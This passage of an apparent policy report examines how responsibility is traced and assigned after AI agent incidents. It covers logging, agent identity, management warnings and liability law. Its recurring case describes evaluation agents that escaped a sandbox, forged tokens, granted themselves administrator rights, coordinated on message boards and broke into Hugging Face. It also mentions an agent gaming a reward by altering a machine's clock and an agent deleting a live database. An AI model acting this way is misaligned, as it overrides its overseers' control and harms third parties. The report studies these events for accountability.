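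Full traces cost money to store and contain people's names, addresses and complaints. OpenTelemetry omits message text unless a company chooses to include it. Text takes little space, but an agent that works in a web browser may log a screenshot at every step. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it when an investigation starts, with longer periods for agents that handle money or can access users' accounts. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept text for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules.

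Thirty days is a short time to keep records. The retailer's manager recognised the fault on day 28, which would have left two days to ask for an extension before the first records disappeared. Some customers also have contracts under which the host stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and they would make such contracts harder to get. A compromise would be to delete the text early but keep the versions, times and request numbers for a year or more, since these take almost no space and reveal little about the customer.

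Version numbers also help protect trade secrets. The harness maker could log "tool description 3" without revealing the description, and investigators would still see that it had stayed the same when the lookup changed. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators controlled access to the text itself in serious cases, on the company's premises if necessary.

### Agent identifiers and delegation credentials

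Much of the searching would be unnecessary if agents carried identification. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an identifier for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, because the model's name would be far too broad. The paper compares this to identifying an individual Boeing 747. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer and that only certain parties can see. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such an identifier would also let a host stop one harmful agent without affecting its other customers.

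An identifier does not prove that anyone authorised the agent. Many agents log in as their user, and the website can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation credentials instead. These build on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" buttons. Each credential identifies both the user who gave permission and the agent that received it, so a service's log shows both from the first request.

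By contrast, OpenAI said that many workloads in its research environment used the same credential for the package server. A log entry with that credential could therefore have come from any of many agents. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, when it repaired the server.

Payment companies have an interest in knowing who authorised a purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which users give permission through a digitally signed mandate tied to one transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants check an agent's identity.

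*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that between a fifth and a quarter of websites refuse an agent that identifies itself, based on a name it cannot prove. This gives owners a reason to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers. In 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search firm, of using undeclared crawlers to get round such blocks, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites the case as a reason to require cryptographic signatures. The cloaking study supports this, because sites did admit an agent from Anthropic whose identity they could verify. Signatures would help honest owners but do little about owners who disguise their agents. Websites can also try to recognise agents by technical fingerprints, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) does, but even a reliable fingerprint of a product would not show which of its many customers was using it.

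In July 2026 the agents broke into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, and no identification scheme would have made them present their own. A missing credential is suspicious only when most legitimate agents have one.

That is a long way off. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Only seven had published the stable names and network addresses by which a website could recognise them, and for 21 the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Several groups are now writing standards:

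- NIST asked for advice on agent identity in February 2026. The concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, sets aside outside agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a victim most needs to trace. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and in November the demonstration project was still at the planning stage.
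- Agent Name Service ties an agent to an internet domain name, so that others can check who runs it. It joined the Linux Foundation, which supports open software projects, on 10 November, as 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026) reported. Its specifications are still drafts, according to its own website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, held an exploratory session on delegation and traceability at its San Francisco meeting.

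Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, calls the competition among agent protocols a land grab. If every large company backs a different scheme, a victim may hold an identifier that its software cannot read.

Identification also exposes people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked after the San Francisco meeting what it would mean for the people agents act for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular users. One remedy is a credential that names the agent but not the person. The scheme in *Towards an Agent-First Web* lets an agent represent an "anonymous" user while carrying a token linked to that user's existing account. A website would then need the token issuer's help to learn the user's name, and someone would have to decide when the website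 may ask.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of a product's parts. Software companies have borrowed the idea from manufacturing so that they can quickly find every product that contains a flawed component. As *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains, two of the main formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP. Both have added fields for AI. An AI bill of materials can list a model's architecture, training process and datasets, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

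In the retailer's case, inventories would help mainly after the fault had been attributed. If forty other shops use the same lookup with the same outdated tool description, inventories would show whom to warn. They could also help a little before attribution, because comparing the February and March lists would show that the lookup had changed version.

The lists would not show that the change was harmful, since neither part was faulty on its own. Even complete knowledge of the parts may not explain a system's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company knew every change it had made, and each had looked beneficial alone. As Ezell and colleagues recount, it could say only that the changes may have made the model flattering in combination.

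An inventory may also be wrong about what is running. From 9 July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the package server to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. A list that identified the image only by name would still have looked correct. Inventories should therefore include a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does.

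Adoption of such lists for AI "remains limited", according to *AIBoMGen* (2026), which attributes this to immature tools, the work of keeping lists up to date and formats that are not always compatible. In one survey it cites, only about half of respondents were familiar with even ordinary software inventories.

### Records that agents can change

This view assumes that the records are genuine. In late June 2026, agents at OpenAI used a forged token to obtain administrator rights over the package server. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that the earlier agents had left there and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An agent with administrator rights over a server can usually also edit or delete the server's logs.

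Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and leave the question open. Ordinary security practice provides part of the answer. A company can immediately send each entry to a separate system that accepts additions but no changes, and give the agent no credentials for it. Agents that can find unknown flaws in software might still get in. Copies at several companies offer some further protection, because an agent would have to make matching changes at the harness maker, the tool provider and the retailer to hide the date error. Dividing records among companies slows investigators down, but it can also protect the evidence if a shared request number lets them compare the copies.

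## The view that warnings exist and managers fail to act on them

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged scanning. Responders had the records they needed to trace it to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. Better logs would not have changed that advice. People who see management as the main problem think that in many AI incidents somebody notices the fault in time and the organisation carries on anyway.

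Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They count 64 days from 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent with forbidden internet access, to 29 July, when the company shut down the last copy of the models involved. That period includes the decisions to let the June run continue and to resume testing on 7 July.

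The four authors also wrote a longer report, published by Princeton University, that treats the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards that a company can answer for like any other. An investigator who took this approach would begin by asking who gave thousands of agents the same password to the package server, who received the alerts, and who approved the restart.

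### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" because they lead people to ask why the model behaved as it did. They argue that this question helps the company by making the incident look new and hard to foresee. A commentary in Fortune (2026) likewise calls such language convenient for AI companies. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, lists what people at the company had to decide: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do once agents were found cooperating to escape, and how soon to resume.

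OpenAI's explanation is that the models were misaligned, meaning they pursued their tasks in ways their developer did not intend. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an "outlier scenario" in which some tasks were impossible, the models had learned to persist for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments.

There is good evidence for this account. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some refused to join when they saw what the others were doing. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded it for getting around obstacles. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site did not allow this. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward. A manager could have read every security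 alert without learning that training encouraged such behaviour, and stricter approvals would not have removed it.

Some of OpenAI's findings support its critics' view, though. When the company repeated the tests with the instructions and harness of its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on a setup that people had chosen. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

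The two sides agree about most of the facts. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that anyone ordered the attack. OpenAI accepts that it ran the tests with reduced safeguards, that a team saw forbidden behaviour in May, and that weaknesses in its response contributed to the incident. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have".

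People still disagree about where an inquiry should start and how much blame follows. "Misaligned" seems a fair description of a tendency that OpenAI could measure and that grew during training. Calling it "rogue" adds only the suggestion that nobody was in charge.

### How a warning gets lost

No one was clearly responsible for handling the sighting in May. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents. A security analyst may see only the hacking expected from a hacking test. An alignment researcher might be alarmed that agents are leaving each other notes, but is not the person on call.

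Alarm fatigue makes this worse. People who hear many harmless alarms respond more slowly to all of them, or stop responding. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that 85 to 99% of hospital alarm signals need no clinical action. It had also received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related events over three and a half years. Alerts about hacking are even easier to discount during a test of hacking skill. That may be why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, although OpenAI has not published their reasoning.

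Each team also knew only part of what had happened. The team in May knew about the message board and the internet access, and the responders in June knew about the board and the route into the network. The leaders who handled the July outage knew about the administrator rights but not the board. Together, these observations describe agents that cooperate, escape and take over machines. Rebuilding the package server in July then removed a clue by wiping the message board as a side effect. The researchers running the evaluation might have connected these observations, but OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

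Finally, managers can face pressure to continue. In September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no additional security measures followed. The Times had seen the messages, which described the gap in monitoring that OpenAI later admitted. This is stronger evidence against management than any of the alerts, because the executives could have changed the tests and were asked to.

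Competition adds to the pressure. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says a company has little incentive to impose safety controls on its own while its rivals do not, and calls this "the fundamental dilemma."

Other reports of early warnings are harder to use as evidence. Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, learned that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link between these events and the July intrusion.

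Some incidents produce no warning. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and discovered three intrusions that nobody had noticed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm*, the test environments had been left unsealed because of a misunderstanding. Managers may be to blame for the misunderstanding, but they had no alert to ignore. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's security tools also raised no alarm while the company's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

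### The moral crumple zone

Holding people accountable for ignored warnings risks putting the blame on a junior employee, because that is often who handled the warning. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

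The standard example is now the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency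 braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone and looked up a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators.

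Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, warned executives by email that the cars were routinely in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The Information, a technology news site, reported this that December.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody charged the executives who received Miller's email or the managers who had cut the second operator.

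Elish's idea explains why an inquiry can stop too soon even when the operator was at fault, as Vasquez was. The on-call staff of 27 June are in a similar position. They gave what turned out to be bad advice, but other people had chosen the test, issued the shared password and left the reasoning monitors off. Calling the agents rogue takes the blame off the on-call staff and everyone above them.

### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

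The main objection to this view is that warnings look obvious only after the disaster. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975 with a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers that the British had won, then asked how likely that outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Their average answer was 57%, compared with 34% among readers who had not been told how the war ended.

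Nguyen and colleagues' own timeline has a problem of this kind. Its entry for 27 June describes a message board on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But METR counted those on a different board, which agents created on 8 July. The responders in June could not have seen them, so the timeline makes their advice look more reckless than it was.

The fair way to judge each decision is by what people knew at the time. In late May, a team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. They could see that the sandbox had leaked without foreseeing an attack on another company. The sensible response was to tell whoever ran the package server and close the route, both modest steps.

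The advice of 27 June is easier to defend, because the test was supposed to produce hacking. To judge it, an investigator would need to compare the alert behind it with the others that staff dismissed that summer. The advice was an ordinary mistake if hundreds of those looked similar and came to nothing, but careless if none of them involved agents using a shared server as a route into the network. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

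The hindsight objection is weakest for the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator control of a server and installed their own software on it. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests within two days, still without the reasoning monitors. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened an inquiry, calls it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour.

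Still, a longer pause might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents got out again through a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Monitoring had a better chance of preventing it. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it had used its knowledge of the incident to make those monitors better at detecting this behaviour, so that estimate also benefits from hindsight.

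The general danger was also known. In May 2026 METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes. OpenAI had contributed models and internal information to that study, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Authority to stop and protection for staff

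One remedy is to give a named person the authority to stop work, and to require that person's approval before it resumes. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on both. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

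Whether the new rule would have stopped the June run depends on what counts as a false positive. The responders correctly identified the source of the scanning and thought it acceptable in a hacking test, and a loose reading of the rule would let them do the same again. Requiring approval before a restart may help more, because on 7 July there was time to ask what the agents had been doing. It would help if the person who approves a restart were not also responsible for meeting the release date.

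At the imaginary appliance retailer, the clerk who corrected the first wrongful refusal would need somewhere to report it, and whoever read the report would need permission to take the agent off warranty questions. But managers have no authority over other companies, so nobody at the retailer could make the tool provider restore the old date format.

People who report problems also need to know that they will keep their jobs. OpenAI fired safety employees Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that it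 fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing.

OpenAI denies this, saying that all three repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", which goes further than the public evidence allows. Even so, employees have good reason to keep quiet if they cannot tell whether their colleagues lost their jobs over a leak or over a warning. Specific written reasons for each dismissal, and a review by someone outside the management chain, would make the difference easier to see.

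### Independent investigation and its limits

Companies rarely publish a full account of their own bad decisions, so people who hold this view want outsiders to investigate. METR has proposed that companies log incidents in which agents misbehave and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, inquiries into the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and narrower ones to provide the basic facts sooner.

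The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research fell well short of that. OpenAI planned for the three investigators to spend two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. It set the dates and the seven questions they could examine. In its July updates, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators could not run it to see how it would behave in other conditions.

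METR had pointed out gaps in the data, but OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, ten days before publication. Until then, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. If METR had kept to the original two-day plan, it would have misunderstood one of the most important participants.

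OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than a hundred. METR negotiated a useful safeguard, a first-page statement on whether OpenAI had made any important redactions without disclosing them in the text. According to the statement, OpenAI had made none.

METR's investigators say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, because there was too much material to read by hand.

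The inquiry was still worthwhile because it corrected the common belief that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to steal answers, and it established how many agents took part. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) nonetheless describes the inquiry's limits as "terrifying". For the argument about management, the most serious limit is that OpenAI's response was out of scope. METR could not ask why staff let the run continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. METR's wider proposal also concentrates on the motives of models and how training produced them, and Nguyen and colleagues think an inquiry should not begin there.

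Arnold and Llerena, two critics quoted by Common Dreams, point out that after a plane crash or derailment, government experts arrive with legal power to compel evidence and preserve records. The NTSB can investigate without being invited and decides for itself what to examine. After the Tempe crash, it published preliminary facts within about two months and its full findings after twenty months, and it examined Uber's staffing and supervision as closely as the software. American law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages, so it can look for causes without deciding who should pay.

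No such body exists for AI. The Senate inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating OpenAI, and they can ask about the decisions that METR could not examine. But they are mainly trying to establish whether the company broke the law, so its lawyers will advise staff with legal liability in mind.

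## The view that responsibility should be fixed in advance by law and contract

The NTSB took twenty months to publish its full findings on the Tempe crash. People who favour a legal approach think a family whose house has burned down should not have to wait that long to learn who will pay for a new one. If a statute names the company that must compensate the victim, that company can pay first and argue with its suppliers afterwards. Engineers would still look for the cause, but compensation and repairs would not depend on their progress.

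The Montreal Convention of 1999 already applies such a rule to airlines. If a passenger is killed or injured in an accident on an international flight, the airline is liable for up to about $200,000, even if it took every care. Above that sum, it can avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. It cannot use the ticket's terms to avoid these rules, but it can claim against the aircraft's manufacturer later. Relatives can therefore receive money before investigators know why the aircraft crashed.

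Medicine also assigns duties without complete knowledge of mechanisms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain, and throughout that time they were accountable for giving the wrong dose. Under the American vaccine compensation programme, someone who develops a listed injury within a listed period after a vaccination does not even have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can show that something else did. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that full traceability is rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where responsibility depends instead on what people decided during design, deployment and oversight, and they see no reason to treat AI differently.

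An airline passenger knows which airline she flew with, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until 20 July 2026, so no liability rule could have helped it before then.

### A $1 million fire under four rules

Suppose the imaginary retailer's agent also answers questions about safety recalls. A manufacturer, now bankrupt, recalled all its tumble dryers made before 1 April 2024. A customer's dryer was made on 5 March 2024. The lookup returns 03/05/2024, the agent reads this as 3 May, and it tells her the dryer is safe. The dryer catches fire and destroys her house, a loss of $1 million.

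The retailer's three suppliers are the model's developer, the harness maker and the tool provider. A court with complete records would put 50% of the fault on the tool provider, which announced the new date format only in a release note. It would put 30% on the harness maker, which did not read the note, and 20% on the retailer, which never tested the agent's safety answers. The developer did nothing wrong. But the customer's records are incomplete. She can prove that the retailer and the tool provider were careless, but not that the harness maker was, because it keeps its tool description secret. The tool provider is also a tiny firm that can pay only $100,000.

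Under fault liability, the customer must prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss. In the first row of the table, each careless company owes only its own share. The second row reverses the burden of proof, so a company counts as careless unless it proves otherwise. The third row puts the burden back on the customer but makes liability joint, so any company at fault owes her the whole sum and can then claim from the others. By then, the harness maker's records have come out. The last row is strict liability, under which the retailer pays for the agent's mistake no matter how careful the retailer was. In this version, the retailer cannot claim from its suppliers.

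| Rule | Customer receives | Retailer's final cost | Harness maker's final cost | Tool provider's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, separate shares | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Reversed burden, separate shares | $600,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Fault, joint liability with later claims | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability on the retailer alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

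Reversing the burden of proof makes up for the missing records but not for the tool provider's lack of funds, and it makes even a blameless developer spend money to prove its innocence. Joint liability addresses the lack of funds, but the customer still has to prove fault against somebody who can pay. If the retailer had tested its agent properly, she could have proved fault only against the tool provider and would have collected $100,000. Strict liability removes that risk but makes the retailer pay for other companies' mistakes.

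Real legal systems mix these rules, and can compensate victims generously without overburdening any one company. Under any mix, the companies need good records to divide the cost among themselves. Fixing responsibility in advance speeds up payment but does not shorten the attribution delay.

The July intrusion shows the appeal of joint liability. The agents left OpenAI's sandbox through flaws in JFrog's package server and used a server that a Modal customer had left open. If a court found all three companies at fault, joint liability would let Hugging Face claim its full damages from OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to pursue the others for their shares.

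### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines strict liability with joint liability and gives claimants considerable help with proof. It expressly treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, and a correction published in May confirmed that it covers products placed on the market after 8 December. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

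A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable even if the defect lay in a component that it chose to integrate, and the component's manufacturer is liable too. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer. If the real manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can claim against the firm that stores and dispatches the product.

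Articles 9 and 10 help a claimant who cannot see inside the product. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. If the damage is typical of a proven defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

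If the technology is so complex that a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, and a company with a complete trace has a much better chance of doing so than one that deleted its logs after 30 days.

In the case of the fire, the harness maker could no longer defeat the claim by keeping its tool description secret. The retailer would probably count as the manufacturer because its name is on the agent, and the date lookup would probably count as a component. The customer could claim the full $1 million from the retailer, whose terms of use could not reduce that amount. The retailer also could not avoid liability by arguing that the fault arose after it launched the agent, because that defence does not cover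 software updates and connected services within the manufacturer's control.

Its best argument might be that the agent merely gave her wrong information. The directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product", and courts have not yet decided how this exclusion applies to software that produces only advice.

A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. Any manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may abolish that defence under certain conditions.

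The directive protects only natural persons, and only against injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. It does not cover a wrongly refused repair, so the retailer's other customers would have to rely on their contracts of sale. Hugging Face could not use the directive because it is a company. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, which would have helped businesses as well. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

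### Duties along the supply chain in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead gives companies duties that regulators enforce, and it contains no right to compensation. The duties discussed here apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not to a warranty chatbot. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name.

A company can become the provider of an AI system it didn't build. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's current text on the AI Act Service Desk, this happens when the company puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the retailer started using its warranty agent to rank job applicants, it would take on all the duties of a provider.

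The original supplier would then have to help. Amendments in July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Careful suppliers will put that restriction in their standard terms, so their customers will lose the help when they most need it.

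Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each supplier of its models, tools, services and components. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

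Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and give competent people the authority to oversee it. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, even if they don't yet know the cause. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would have preserved the evidence that 30-day deletion destroys. But this duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so the cloud host's copy might still be deleted.

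None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that they postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

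The written agreements may be hard to obtain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that a company using a model through a cloud host often has no contract with the model's developer. An agent may also call a web service for the first time while it is running, and the service's owner may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system. Such services are often free to use but not open-source, so the exemption does not clearly cover them. Schnurr worries that suppliers who find their duties uncertain or excessive will refuse to serve high-risk customers. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and those companies would benefit from lighter duties, but his point about the web service is hard to dispute.

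### California's ban on blaming the AI

California took a much smaller step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still raise other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

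The law therefore removes one defence and leaves the rest of liability law unchanged. California's ordinary rule is still fault liability, which the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) summarises as responsibility for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. In the fire case, the retailer could not argue that the agent misread the date by itself, but it could still blame the harness maker. The customer would benefit more from an older Californian rule that makes careless defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as the loss of a house.

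If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but METR's May 2026 report on agents that escaped from sandboxes would make that difficult.

A defendant can also make the opposite argument, that the AI decided nothing, and AB 316 would not bar that defence. In a class action that began in 2023, families of deceased patients allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care that doctors had approved. According to Killoran and Park, UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

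### Indemnities, caps, audits and notice

Once a victim has been compensated, contracts largely determine how the companies involved divide the cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. AI suppliers have been most willing to offer indemnities for copyright claims, but these would not cover damage from a fire. In September 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants.

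Liability caps matter more. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the retailer pays the harness maker $60,000 a year under such a cap. In the joint liability example, the retailer would recover $60,000 from the harness maker instead of $300,000. It would still recover $100,000 from the tool provider, because the two have no contract and so no cap applies. The retailer would bear $840,000 of the loss, although it was only one-fifth to blame. The EU directive forbids contract terms that limit liability to the victim, but not terms that limit what companies owe each other.

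Audit rights and notice clauses cost suppliers less and would do more to shorten delays. An audit right would let the retailer's engineers read the harness maker's tool description after an incident, subject to confidentiality. A notice clause could require 30 days' warning of any change to a data format, sent to a named person who must reply. Such a clause would probably have prevented the fault. Because the tool provider supplies the harness maker, the retailer would also need the harness maker to promise to demand the same notice from its own suppliers. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard contract or go without.

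Supplier contracts are mostly confidential, but disputes occasionally reveal their terms. After SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying its models. According to The State of AI, OpenAI said that this was the longest notice the agreement allowed, and that it could end the agreement only because of a clause on changes of ownership. Without a notice period, every product that relied on this supply could have stopped working immediately.

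### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Four companies were involved. PocketOS was the customer, Cursor made the coding agent, Anthropic developed the Claude Opus 4.6 model behind it, and Railway hosted the data.

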